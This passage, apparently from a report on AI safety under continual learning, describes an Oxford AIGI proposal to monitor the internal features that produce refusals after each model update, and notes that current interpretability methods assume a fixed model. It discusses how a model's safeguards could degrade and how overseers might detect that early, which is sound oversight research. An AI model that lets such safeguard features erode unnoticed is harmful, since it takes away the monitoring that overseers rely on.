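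Oxford AIGI therefore also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could check after each update whether those features were still intact, perhaps before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods for finding such features assume a fixed model, and researchers don't yet have mature ways to track the features as the model learns. Oxford AIGI judged in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models, which leaves some time to develop these tools.
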